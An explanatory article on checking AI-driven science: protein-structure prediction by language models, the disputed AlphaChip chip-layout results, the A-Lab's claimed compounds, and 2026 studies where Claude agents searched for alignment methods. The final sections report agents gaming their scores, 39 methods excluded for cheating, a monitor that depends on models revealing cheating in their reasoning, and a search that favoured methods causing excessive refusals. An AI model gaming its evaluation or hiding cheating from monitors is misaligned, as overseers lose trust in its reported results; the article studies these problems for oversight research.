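General-purpose language models can now also predict protein structures, which makes it harder to keep a test blind. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that AI coding agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they could not. *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang) argues that general-purpose models mostly remember proteins from their training data.

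*General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) tried to avoid this by using structures released from August 2026 onwards. For one enzyme, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 correctly labelled 82 percent of the amino acids as belonging to a helix, a strand or neither, but answering "helix" every time would have scored 87 percent because the protein is almost entirely helical. None of the 19 contacts that the study scored for this protein was right, and the model also named the wrong kind of enzyme.

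Fable 5.2 did much better on a plant protein whose database entry had an uninformative name. It correctly identified the protein as a protein-cutting enzyme and suggested, also correctly, that it might remove a small tag called ubiquitin from other proteins. But a preprint describing this family of enzymes had appeared in December 2025, eight months before the structure came out, and the model may have trained on it. CASP's organisers ask experimenters to hold back preprints as well as structures for this reason.

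## Disputed claims in chip layout and materials discovery

After each round of CASP, anyone can compare AlphaFold's predictions with the measured structures, but outsiders cannot check AlphaChip, Google's system for laying out computer chips, in the same way because Google has not released most of the circuits in its 2021 paper. Other researchers tested the system on their own circuits, and the two sides disagree about whether those tests were fair. In a 2023 paper, the developers of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported that it had made 41 new compounds. Other chemists drew the opposite conclusion from the same published measurements.

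### Placing the large blocks on a chip

A section of a modern chip may contain a few hundred large components called macros, which are mostly memory, and hundreds of thousands or even millions of small ones called standard cells. In macro placement, engineers decide where the macros go. The macros must not overlap and must leave room for the cells and wires. A bad arrangement makes the wires longer, which wastes power and slows signals.

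Nobody knows the exact length of a wire until software has routed it, so placement programs use an estimate. They find the smallest rectangle that contains the points the wire has to connect, then add its width and height. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7.

In June 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a learning system could lay out a chip section in under six hours. They wrote that its layouts matched or beat those of human engineers on all the key measures, including power, speed and area. Their main results covered five sections of the TPU, Google's own AI chip. The system, later named AlphaChip, works in a loop:

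1. A program divides the chip section into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters.
2. A neural network places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid square.
3. An older method, which treats connections as springs, positions the clusters.
4. The program scores the layout, and the network learns from the score before it tries again.

The score is a proxy with three parts, and lower is better:

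score = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Wire length is the rectangle estimate, scaled to the size of the chip section. Density is the average for the most crowded tenth of the grid squares, and congestion estimates how scarce wiring space will be in the worst places. The score adds wire length, half the density and half the congestion, so one AlphaChip layout with values of 0.092, 0.509 and 0.829 scored 0.092 + 0.2545 + 0.4145 = 0.761. The formula doesn't measure whether signals arrive on time. Engineers learn the real timing, power and wire length only after commercial software has placed the cells and routed the wires.

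### The 2023 replication

Google released code in January 2022, but not the TPU circuits. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt at the University of California, San Diego, to test the method with this code. Google had supplied the spring-like placement and the scoring only as programs without source code, so the team worked out what they did and rewrote them. The team also found that the code expected rough starting positions from a commercial tool, which the *Nature* paper had not mentioned. It was also unclear how to weight density and congestion in the score. The *Nature* paper gave 0.01 for both, the code used 1 for density and 0.5 for congestion, and Google engineers recommended 0.5 for both.

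The team wrote its own version of simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that Google had used for comparison but left out of the released code. The method starts with any layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps changes that improve the layout and occasionally accepts one that makes it worse, so that it does not get stuck on a layout that no small change can improve when better ones exist.

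The test circuits were three open designs, called Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool Group, with 133, 220 and 324 macros. The team prepared each in two manufacturing technologies, 45 and 12 nanometres, and finished every layout with the same commercial software. These are the results for BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, where lower is better in every column:

| Method | Score | Wire length | Total timing violations |
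|---|---|---|---|
| Google's code | 1.021 | 36.8 m | 1,041 ns |
| Simulated annealing | 0.921 | 30.9 m | 1,840 ns |
| RePlAce (academic software) | 1.346 | 33.0 m | 6,723 ns |
| AutoDMP (Nvidia) | 1.007 | 23.4 m | 1,183 ns |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 1.022 | 23.1 m | 356 ns |
| Human experts | 1.275 | 25.9 m | 322 ns |

The human layout had the best timing and needed 30 percent less wire than the layout from Google's code, but a search guided by the score would have rejected it because its score was among the worst.

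Simulated annealing scored better than Google's code on four of the six test cases and produced shorter wires on five, while Google's code had better total timing on four. Simulated annealing also scored better on each of 17 older public circuits.

To see how well the score predicted the final measurements, the team compared 15 good layouts of Ariane in pairs. The correlations it reports imply that the layout with the better score also had shorter wires in about 66 of the 105 pairs, and lower power in about 55, which is barely more than chance would give.

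### Markov's analysis

Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, compared these results with an unpublished study by a second group at Google. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) argues that five TPU circuits were too few, because timing results vary so much between runs that a lucky run can look like an improvement. The six-hour figure also left out pre-training, in which the network first trains on other circuits. On Ariane, Google's code took 32.31 hours without pre-training, simulated annealing took 12.5 hours, and Cadence's tool took about three minutes.

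Markov also cites a 2023 open contest in which the organisers tested macro placement programs on 198 hidden circuits. The top six teams reported using conventional optimisation without machine learning. Google did not enter, and the contest penalised programs that took longer than ten minutes, so the results are weak evidence of the quality AlphaChip can reach when given more time.

Markov was not a neutral party, since he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and had co-authored the unpublished Google study. Goldie and colleagues complain that he did not disclose these facts in the version published in November 2024, *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, though his preprint from that April includes both. The Google study matters because its authors could use real TPU circuits, and Markov says they found little benefit from pre-training. A Google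 committee refused to let them publish it, saying the experiments did not support the conclusions. Outsiders cannot tell who was right because they do not have the circuits.

### Google's reply and a second replication

In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean reply that the San Diego team did not run their method. Their main objection is that the team skipped pre-training, which they compare to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, on a version that had never seen a game. In their test on Ariane, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the quality that a pre-trained one reached in six. They also object that the team used too little computing power, stopped training too early and chose circuits in outdated technologies, which have different wiring problems from Google's chips.

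The San Diego team had a reason for leaving out pre-training, since Google's own instructions said that training from scratch gave results as good as those in the paper or better. But the *Nature* results did depend on pre-trained networks, so the objection was a fair one. It was also testable, as were the others. The same group tested them in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2026:

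| Objection | 2023 replication | Updated study |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | None | Google's own pre-trained network, released in 2024 |
| 20 times fewer experience collectors (programs that generate trial layouts) | 26, against Google's 512 | 256 |
| Half the graphics processors | 8, against Google's 16 | 8 |
| Training stopped early | 200 rounds | Up to 400, with fresh attempts after failures |
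| Unrepresentative circuits | 45 and 12 nm | 7 nm added, including Google's version of Ariane |

The team did not fully match Google's hardware. It cites a 2022 paper in which Google researchers reported that extra collectors speed up training without improving the final layout. Goldie and colleagues use the same paper to argue that more processors give better results, but the experiment they cite used at most eight, so it does not show what sixteen would add.

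Pre-training did reduce the wire needed for BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, from 47.8 metres with an untrained network to 33.2 metres with Google's pre-trained one. Simulated annealing, which the team had also improved, produced a layout that needed 28.9 metres and took about 900 processor-hours, compared with AlphaChip's 21,500.

Simulated annealing beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on score in six of nine test cases and on wire length in seven. AlphaChip had better total timing in six, but a single run could easily put either method ahead on that measure. When the team trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on one circuit, the timing violations ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds.

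Google's version of Ariane is the best check on whether the team ran AlphaChip properly. The team scored 0.761 on this circuit, better than Google's published 0.787 (lower is better). Simulated annealing scored 0.750, and its estimated wire length was 14 percent shorter. The team then joined four copies of the circuit into one with 532 macros. AlphaChip could handle this only with pre-training, and simulated annealing was slightly ahead again.

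In 2023 the team found that starting positions from a commercial tool shortened AlphaChip's wires by up to 10 percent. Goldie and colleagues called that experiment contrived because the team had placed all the components at a single point instead of skipping the step that used the positions. In the updated study, the team no longer found this benefit with the newer code and a 7-nanometre circuit.

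The argument about the score is harder to settle. Goldie and colleagues point out that the 2023 comparison included only layouts with scores below 0.9, and that excluding bad layouts makes any correlation look weaker. The updated study used 30 layouts of a 7-nanometre circuit but again included only good ones. The score correlated somewhat better with wire length than before, but hardly at all with timing. It may well separate terrible layouts from decent ones, which would be enough to guide the early part of a search, but it seems to be a poor guide to timing near the end, when the search is choosing between good layouts.

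These experiments test the software Google released, run as the 2021 paper describes. They leave out DREAMPlace, a newer program Google now recommends for placing the standard cells, and they cannot test the original results on the five TPU circuits. To check those results, outsiders would need the five circuits, the 20 others Google used for pre-training and the human layouts it used for comparison. The 12-nanometre results also rely on private data, because they use a manufacturer's confidential technology. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the processed 45-nanometre circuits behind the 2023 study without receiving them. The San Diego team has since put its code and data online, and other researchers have reproduced its simulated annealing results.

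### Layouts in Google's own chips

Google also cites its use of the layouts as evidence. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium, plus seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor. They report that the system's lead over human experts grew with each TPU generation. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*, Goldie and Mirhoseini argued that manufacture at this scale gives their work a level of validation that almost no other paper has.

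Unlike a benchmark, manufacture proves that AlphaChip's layouts obeyed the factory's rules and produced working chips, which run in Google's data centres. But a layout from a competing method would also produce a working chip, and engineers normally build only one version. To show that AlphaChip's layout was better, Google would have to publish what the alternatives achieved on the same circuit. NASA's engineers could compare the evolved antenna with the helix because they measured both on the same model spacecraft.

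Google compared AlphaChip with two commercial tools in May 2020, but it has published only the totals. For each of 20 TPU circuits, the responsible engineer ranked layouts by their final measurements without knowing which method had produced them, and seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4, with three ties, and the other by 15 to 1, with four ties. Blind ranking protects against favouritism, but it does not show whether the commercial tools were set up well, and Google says that the vendors' licences prohibit it from publishing the details.

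Markov suggests that Google may have been "dogfooding", which means using an in-house product even if it is inferior, perhaps on parts of the chip that do not limit its speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and its engineers took a long time to trust the layouts. The growing number of layouts makes it unlikely that Google was using a bad tool for publicity, but the tool could still be about as good as the alternatives and suit Google's engineers.

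Other companies now offer similar evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had improved circuits in its own chip, Jalapeño. Here too, the company that built the AI system was the customer that judged the result.

### *Nature*'s investigation and the position in 2026

Kahng had reviewed Google's paper for *Nature* and written an admiring commentary to go with it. On 20 September 2023 the journal added a note warning readers that the performance claims were in question, and the next day it retracted the commentary because Kahng had changed his mind. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum by the Google team. The journal's explanation is known mainly from a message quoted by Goldie and colleagues, in which an editor wrote that "there is little that actually needs correcting". The addendum came with a pre-trained network and results for one more private TPU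 circuit.

Satrajit Chatterjee, who led the unpublished Google study, had meanwhile sued the company for wrongful dismissal and alleged that the research was fraudulent. Google's researchers deny the allegation. They cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee said he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. The replications cannot settle whether there was fraud, because a method can do worse on new circuits even if its earlier results were reported honestly.

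The addendum did not satisfy the critics. In Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar*, Moshe Vardi of Rice University says that people cannot call Google's claims wrong, but that Google could have published results on public circuits. The magazine asked Google for such results and did not get them. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University told the magazine that Google's method needed 35 percent more wire than RePlAce on average over 18 chips. Madden's numbers for Google's method came from the San Diego team, so his figure is not separate confirmation.

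Neither side has conceded since. The updated study found no published case, up to November 2025, of outsiders reproducing the *Nature* claims. Researchers still build on the idea. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip with first treating macro placement as a problem for reinforcement learning, says that it learns inefficiently, and proposes learning from human experts' layouts instead. On public circuits, the evidence now favours the older methods in most comparisons of wire length and in all comparisons of computing resources used. The claim that AlphaChip beat Google's engineers on five TPU circuits in 2021 still rests on Google's own account.

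### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

In November 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues in Berkeley, California, reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from databases of computed crystal structures and were predicted to be stable. Programs trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces, ground the products and measured them with X-rays. If a product contained too little of the target, another program could propose a new recipe.

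The X-ray measurement was real, but software had to decide what it meant. A crystal consists of regularly spaced layers of atoms, and X-rays reflect strongly from layers a distance d apart only at an angle θ for which

wavelength = 2 × d × sin θ

A powder therefore produces a series of peaks at particular angles, whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. Nobody had measured the patterns of the target compounds, so the team calculated them from the predicted structures. It then used machine-learning models to identify the likely compounds in each powder.

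Another program checked the suggestion by Rietveld refinement. This method calculates the pattern that a mixture of the suggested compounds should produce, then adjusts the spacing of the atoms and the amount of each compound to match the measured pattern as closely as possible. The A-Lab counted a target as made if its estimated share of the product was more than half. However, refinement only fits the structures it is given, so if the true structure is missing, the program can still return a percentage for a wrong one. Chemists guard against this by checking the fit, especially for peaks that appear in only one of the two patterns.

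### A second look at the X-ray patterns

Chemists began to question the results within days. Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues then went through the published patterns by hand. Their 2024 re-analysis in *PRX Energy* covers 43 products, two more than the headline figure. They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Some of the problems were poor fits that a trained chemist would have rejected. The most common problem was subtler and came from the predictions, which gave every element its own fixed positions in the crystal. In many real materials, two similar elements share the same positions at random, which chemists call disorder. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably already-known disordered materials.

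This can happen with magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which have the same crystal structure and mix freely, with the two metals scattered at random over the same positions. A computer predicting the structure of a compound with three magnesium atoms to each nickel atom might instead put nickel at the corners of a cube and magnesium at the centres of its faces. This ordered structure is listed in databases as a different material, but its strongest X-ray peaks are in almost the same places as those of the random mixture.

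Only the weaker peaks distinguish the ordered structure from the random mixture. In the ordered structure, layers that contain both metals alternate with layers whose only metal is magnesium. Neighbouring layers are about 2.1 Å apart, so the pattern repeats every 4.2 Å. X-rays with the usual wavelength of 1.54 Å reflect from this repeat at θ = 10.6°, which produces a peak at about 21° because charts plot 2θ. In the random mixture, all the layers are the same on average, so reflections from neighbouring layers cancel at this angle and there is no peak. A chemist who finds no peak at 21° should therefore conclude that the powder is the familiar mixture, but a program given only the ordered structure may match the strong peaks and report a success.

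Ceder accepted that a person could produce better fits than the software had, but defended the paper, saying its purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Nobody disputes that the robots mixed, heated and measured the powders, so part of that claim stands. But the quality of the fits also mattered to the search, because the software's identifications determined which recipes counted as successes and when the laboratory stopped looking for a better one. A mistaken identification could therefore end the search early.

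### Missing circuits and published patterns

The A-Lab's critics worked from the original team's measurements, so they did not have to make any of the compounds again, and nobody could object that they had run the wrong experiment. They published their first full analysis in January 2024, less than two months after the A-Lab paper. The San Diego team took about a year to rebuild and test Google's method, then spent three more years dealing with objections to how it had done so.

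Re-analysis would not reveal that a robot had mislabelled a sample. Where a pattern is too blurred to show the weak peaks, re-analysis can show that the evidence for a new compound is missing, but to identify the powder, someone would have to make the material again and measure it more precisely. The San Diego experiments show how AlphaChip performs on circuits that its developers did not choose, which no study of Google's original data could do, but they cannot confirm or correct any number in the 2021 paper.

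## AI-generated alignment techniques and their tests

In two 2026 studies of AI-generated alignment techniques, teams of Claude agents spent days looking for better ways to train other models. The agents could see a score and tried to raise it. The researchers then tested the best techniques on tasks and models that had not been used in the search. Anthropic has published code and test data for both studies, so outsiders can repeat most of the experiments. Google, by contrast, never released most of the circuits that critics needed to check AlphaChip.

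### Training a strong model with a weak one

People train today's models partly by judging their answers, but future models may do work that people cannot judge reliably. In 2023 a group at OpenAI that included Leike, Sutskever and Wu proposed an experiment to study this problem in advance. A weak model replaces the human supervisor and labels the training examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from these labels. The group found that the strong model consistently performed better than the weak one.

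In spring 2026 nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to improve on this, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The main task was to learn which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and the student had 4 billion. The agents' score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

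PGR = (student − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is the same model's accuracy when trained on correct labels instead. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that is right 75 percent of the time has a PGR of (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 0.75. A student only as accurate as its teacher has a PGR of 0.

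Each agent had its own workspace, could read the others' findings on a shared forum, and could send predictions to a server that returned the PGR. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. They also did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed workflow.

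Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

The comparison favored the agents, which could invent new methods and start from the human team's code, while the people tuned existing methods. The agents could also request as many scores as they liked, so the test questions gradually became part of the search. Luck is unlikely to explain such a wide gap, but the same method would probably score below 0.97 on fresh questions.

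### Mathematics, code and a production model

The better evidence comes from tasks not used in the search. Wen and colleagues used two methods that the agents had found on the chat task to train models to recognise correct mathematical solutions and correct programs. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the human result was about half that. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgement before training, which was much poorer for code.

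Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems that Anthropic uses to train its products. The half-point gain was within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify this method as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, so the trial does not show how the 0.97 method would have performed. Anthropic, however, describes the trial as a test of the agents' "most effective" method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also calls the method the best.

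The method that failed corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and combines this with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the strong model thinks there is an 80 percent chance that people prefer reply A, but the teacher, which is right 70 percent of the time on such examples, has chosen B. The probability of A is then

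(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so the method overrules the teacher. If the strong model has no opinion, 0.5 replaces both 0.8 and 0.2, the answer is 0.30, and the teacher's choice stands. Something like this happened with Sonnet 4. When the researchers asked it to choose A or B without any reasoning, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking would have helped, but they did not test this.

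### An "alien" method

Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, but they call a few of them alien. Their example is Overlap Density, which had a PGR of 0.75. It decides which of the teacher's labels the student should learn from:

1. Give each training example to the strong model and record the list of numbers that the model uses to represent it. These numbers place the example at a point in an abstract space, with similar examples nearby.
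2. Fit a simple classifier to the other examples, and raise this example's score if the classifier can predict the teacher's label from its position.
3. Raise the score if the example's nearest neighbours have the same label.
4. Raise the score if the example is in a crowded part of the space.
5. Raise the score if the teacher was fairly sure of the label but not certain. The ideal is a confidence of about 89 percent.
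6. Keep the half of the examples with the highest scores, with a balance between the two possible labels, and train the strong model on them.

Much of this makes sense in hindsight. If the teacher labels ten similar examples and gets one wrong, the method tends to discard the wrong label because it differs from the others. Consistent mistakes would be harder to remove. If the teacher always chose the longer reply, its labels would be consistent, and the method would probably keep them.

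The fifth step is less obvious, because a person might well have kept the labels the teacher was most certain of. Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.68, starts with those labels. According to the published outline of Overlap Density, the reason to avoid them is that extreme confidence can come from a shortcut.

People could follow even the alien method. Wen and colleagues write that they needed far less time to understand and check the agents' ideas than they would have needed to propose such ideas themselves. They expect this to change if agents are rewarded only for their scores, and suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow. Anthropic uses the term "alien science" for a future in which people can no longer easily verify the models' ideas. Lean can certify a proof that nobody understands, but a high PGR is evidence only about the data and models used to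 measure it. It is also hard to predict where else a technique will work if nobody understands it.

### Fixes for ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already knew how to measure. After other agents surveyed the literature, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all. Each method had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to retrain a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

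For each benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. These are the results for the best methods, combined across three to five benchmarks:

| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Pursuing a measurable stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
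| Deception | Saying, under pressure, what the model knows is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request disguised by a trick | 67% |
| Social bias | Writing differently about people because of their group | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
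| Hallucination | Making claims that the source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The combined score is a geometric mean. For three benchmarks, this means multiplying the three results and taking the cube root. It punishes a method that neglects one benchmark, as these made-up results show:

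| Gap closed on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 90%, 90%, 5% | 62% | 34% |
| 95%, 95%, 0% | 63% | 0% |

An ordinary average would rank the last method first, even though it brings no improvement on one benchmark. The figure for sycophancy is low because the scoring used here penalizes a poor result on any single benchmark. The winning method closed 68 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 33 percent on another, so it must have closed less than 10 percent on the third to score 26 percent overall.

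### The code monitor and the frozen mini-papers

Before an agent could train a model, another copy of Claude read the agent's code. This monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or took training examples from Claude or any larger model. Without the second rule, an agent could have copied Claude's good behaviour into the small model, which would not help developers whose model is already the best available. Approval covered only the exact code the monitor had read, so an agent that changed anything had to apply again.

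The agent also had to write a mini-paper explaining the method, why the agent expected it to work, the related research and the training data. The system froze this text before anyone saw a result and later published it unchanged beside the score, so the agent could not invent a new explanation to fit the outcome. A second monitor compared the mini-paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed or an important detail was missing.

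The mini-paper for the best deception method begins with a weakness of small models. A model may have learned that the capital of Australia is Canberra but still answer "Sydney" when the prompt includes a document with that error. The method takes the model's answer to a neutral question and trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt contains the false claim. Training only on such prompts might teach the model to contradict every claim in a prompt, so the agent added matching prompts in which the claim is true. The two versions differ only in whether the claim is true, so the model has to learn to respond to that difference.

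Even with the explanation frozen, a winning method's high score could still be lucky, because most winners were the best of 150 or more and the scores were noisy. A high-scoring method also may not work for the reason its mini-paper gives. Chen and colleagues investigated this for sycophancy by limiting which training techniques the agents could use. The agents closed at most 6 percent of the gap when they could only train the model to imitate example answers, 19 percent when they could also train it to match a frozen copy of itself, and 26 percent with no restrictions. Each figure comes from a single run, but the large difference suggests that most of the gain came from the training technique rather than the examples.

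### Hidden benchmarks and audits

For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid from the agents one benchmark that tested the same kind of misbehaviour with different material. The hidden benchmark for power seeking used a new set of text-adventure games. The one for prompt injection had the model operate software tools instead of giving it a passage of text. File permissions prevented the agents from reading any of this data. For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

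A hidden benchmark can still miss a narrow fix, as an additional experiment on prompt injection shows. This time Chen and colleagues let the agents see their score on only one benchmark. They then ran the winning method on the others:

| Prompt-injection benchmark | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| The one that the agents used | 71% |
| Second benchmark, not used in this run | 2% |
| Third benchmark, not used in this run | −12% |
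| The hidden benchmark | 69% |

The method did almost as well on the hidden benchmark as on the one it had trained for, but it had no effect on the second benchmark and made the model slightly worse on the third. Researchers who had looked only at the hidden benchmark would have thought the method was a general solution. Three similar teams worked on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark, and each team's winning method also had almost no average effect on the benchmarks that team had not used. Hidden tests are therefore more convincing when there are several and they differ from each other.

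Chen and colleagues also wanted another test because they had used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so its results for the chosen methods were no longer unbiased. They tested these methods with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new situations, talked to the model under test, and then rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The agents' methods improved the ratings for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

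For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the ranking. The winners compare as follows if 1 counts as a perfect audit score:

| Failure | Benchmark gap closed | Audit rating before and after | Audit gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 79% | 8.7 → 2.1 | 86% |
| Deception | 82% | 7.5 → 5.7 | 28% |

The deception fix was much weaker than the other fix in open-ended conversation, though the two looked equally good on the benchmarks. In the audit, a mid-ranked deception method did about as well as the winner, so the agents' later benchmark gains may not have made the model any more honest.

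The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of those the agents had trained, though these larger models still had at most 14 billion parameters.

### The capability check

A model can become safer by becoming useless, so Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on exam questions, school mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method only if the 95 percent confidence interval for one of these scores was entirely below the untrained model's interval.

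This rule is lenient because the test has so few questions. A model that follows 70 percent of 200 instructions has a confidence interval of about 6 points either side, so its score can fall by about 13 points before the intervals from before and after the drop stop overlapping. The winning methods reduced the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them, but all the methods passed.

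Although no single drop is conclusive, ten drops out of ten would happen only about once in a thousand times if training had no real effect and drops and rises were equally likely. The runs share some models and all the questions, so the true probability is higher, but chance is still a poor explanation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can only rule out a collapse. The first version of their paper says that the methods work while "preserving general capability". The later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), says "largely preserving" and removes "reliably" from the title.

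### Twenty-eight human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They spent up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The team implemented these and scored them under the same rules. On each of the seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

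The people could not see how their ideas performed or try again, while the agents saw a score after each of about 150 attempts. The scoring also penalized untested proposals heavily, because one neglected benchmark or a failed capability check reduced the total to zero. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the people 20 percent. But the agents' figure averages the best methods from several long searches, while the people's figure averages six first drafts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that agents could search for promising methods for people to refine.

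In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues compared human and AI ideas more evenly. They started 30 new searches from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Agents in both groups could read the same literature, and the two groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, because the agents' methods soon became similar. In the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, different starting points had helped a great deal.

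Few of the winning methods would count as alien. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposals used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For deception, the best agent and the best human researcher shared the central idea of teaching the model to give the answer it would have given without pressure.

Chen and colleagues then reran two of the searches with a judge that rejected unsurprising proposals. The winning method for power seeking did as well as before on the benchmarks and much better in the audit. For sycophancy, the more unusual method closed 34 percent of the benchmark gap instead of 23 percent, but it did worse in the audit and was barely better than the untrained model.

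### Larger models and an early version of Claude

In these experiments, a strong Claude model improved much weaker ones. Developers will eventually want help with models stronger than any they already have, so Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could improve a stronger one. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training examples but not change the training method. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best set of about 2,400 examples closed 65 percent of the gap in a Petri audit of ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72 percent.

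This went much better than the trial with Sonnet 4, but the test was easier in one respect. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise its Petri rating, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Anthropic's own training had to prepare the model for many situations the audit did not cover. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The audit covers only ten known failures, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that such tests can miss what matters.

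Two week-long searches on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters show how much the choice of method depends on the checks applied alongside a score. The agents again worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. On the smaller model, the best method that passed every check closed 22 percent of the gap by a combined measure. Another closed 48 percent, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it made the model refuse harmless requests more often. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. A model that refuses more has fewer chances to say something harmful, so without this check the search would have chosen a method that made the model less helpful and reported a larger gain in safety.

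### Exploited scores, and similar work elsewhere

Agents in both studies sometimes exploited the scoring instead of improving the technique. No one on Wen's team had predicted how they would do this, and when the team closed one gap, the agents found others. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Limiting how many scores an agent could request helped only when the limit was very low, around ten in hundreds of hours.

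In the later study, a monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 methods (2.4 percent) for cheating. One of these had ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, but none had won. The count includes only the cheating that the monitor detected. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

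No outside group appears to have published a replication of either study by early December 2026. Anyone can rerun the experiments on open models, but only Anthropic can repeat those on Sonnet 4 and the early Opus 4.8.

OpenAI also uses agents for research. The number of experiments per researcher there reached a record in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026), and agents now handle much of the troubleshooting. OpenAI says people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. These reports are about its research in general, not alignment in particular.

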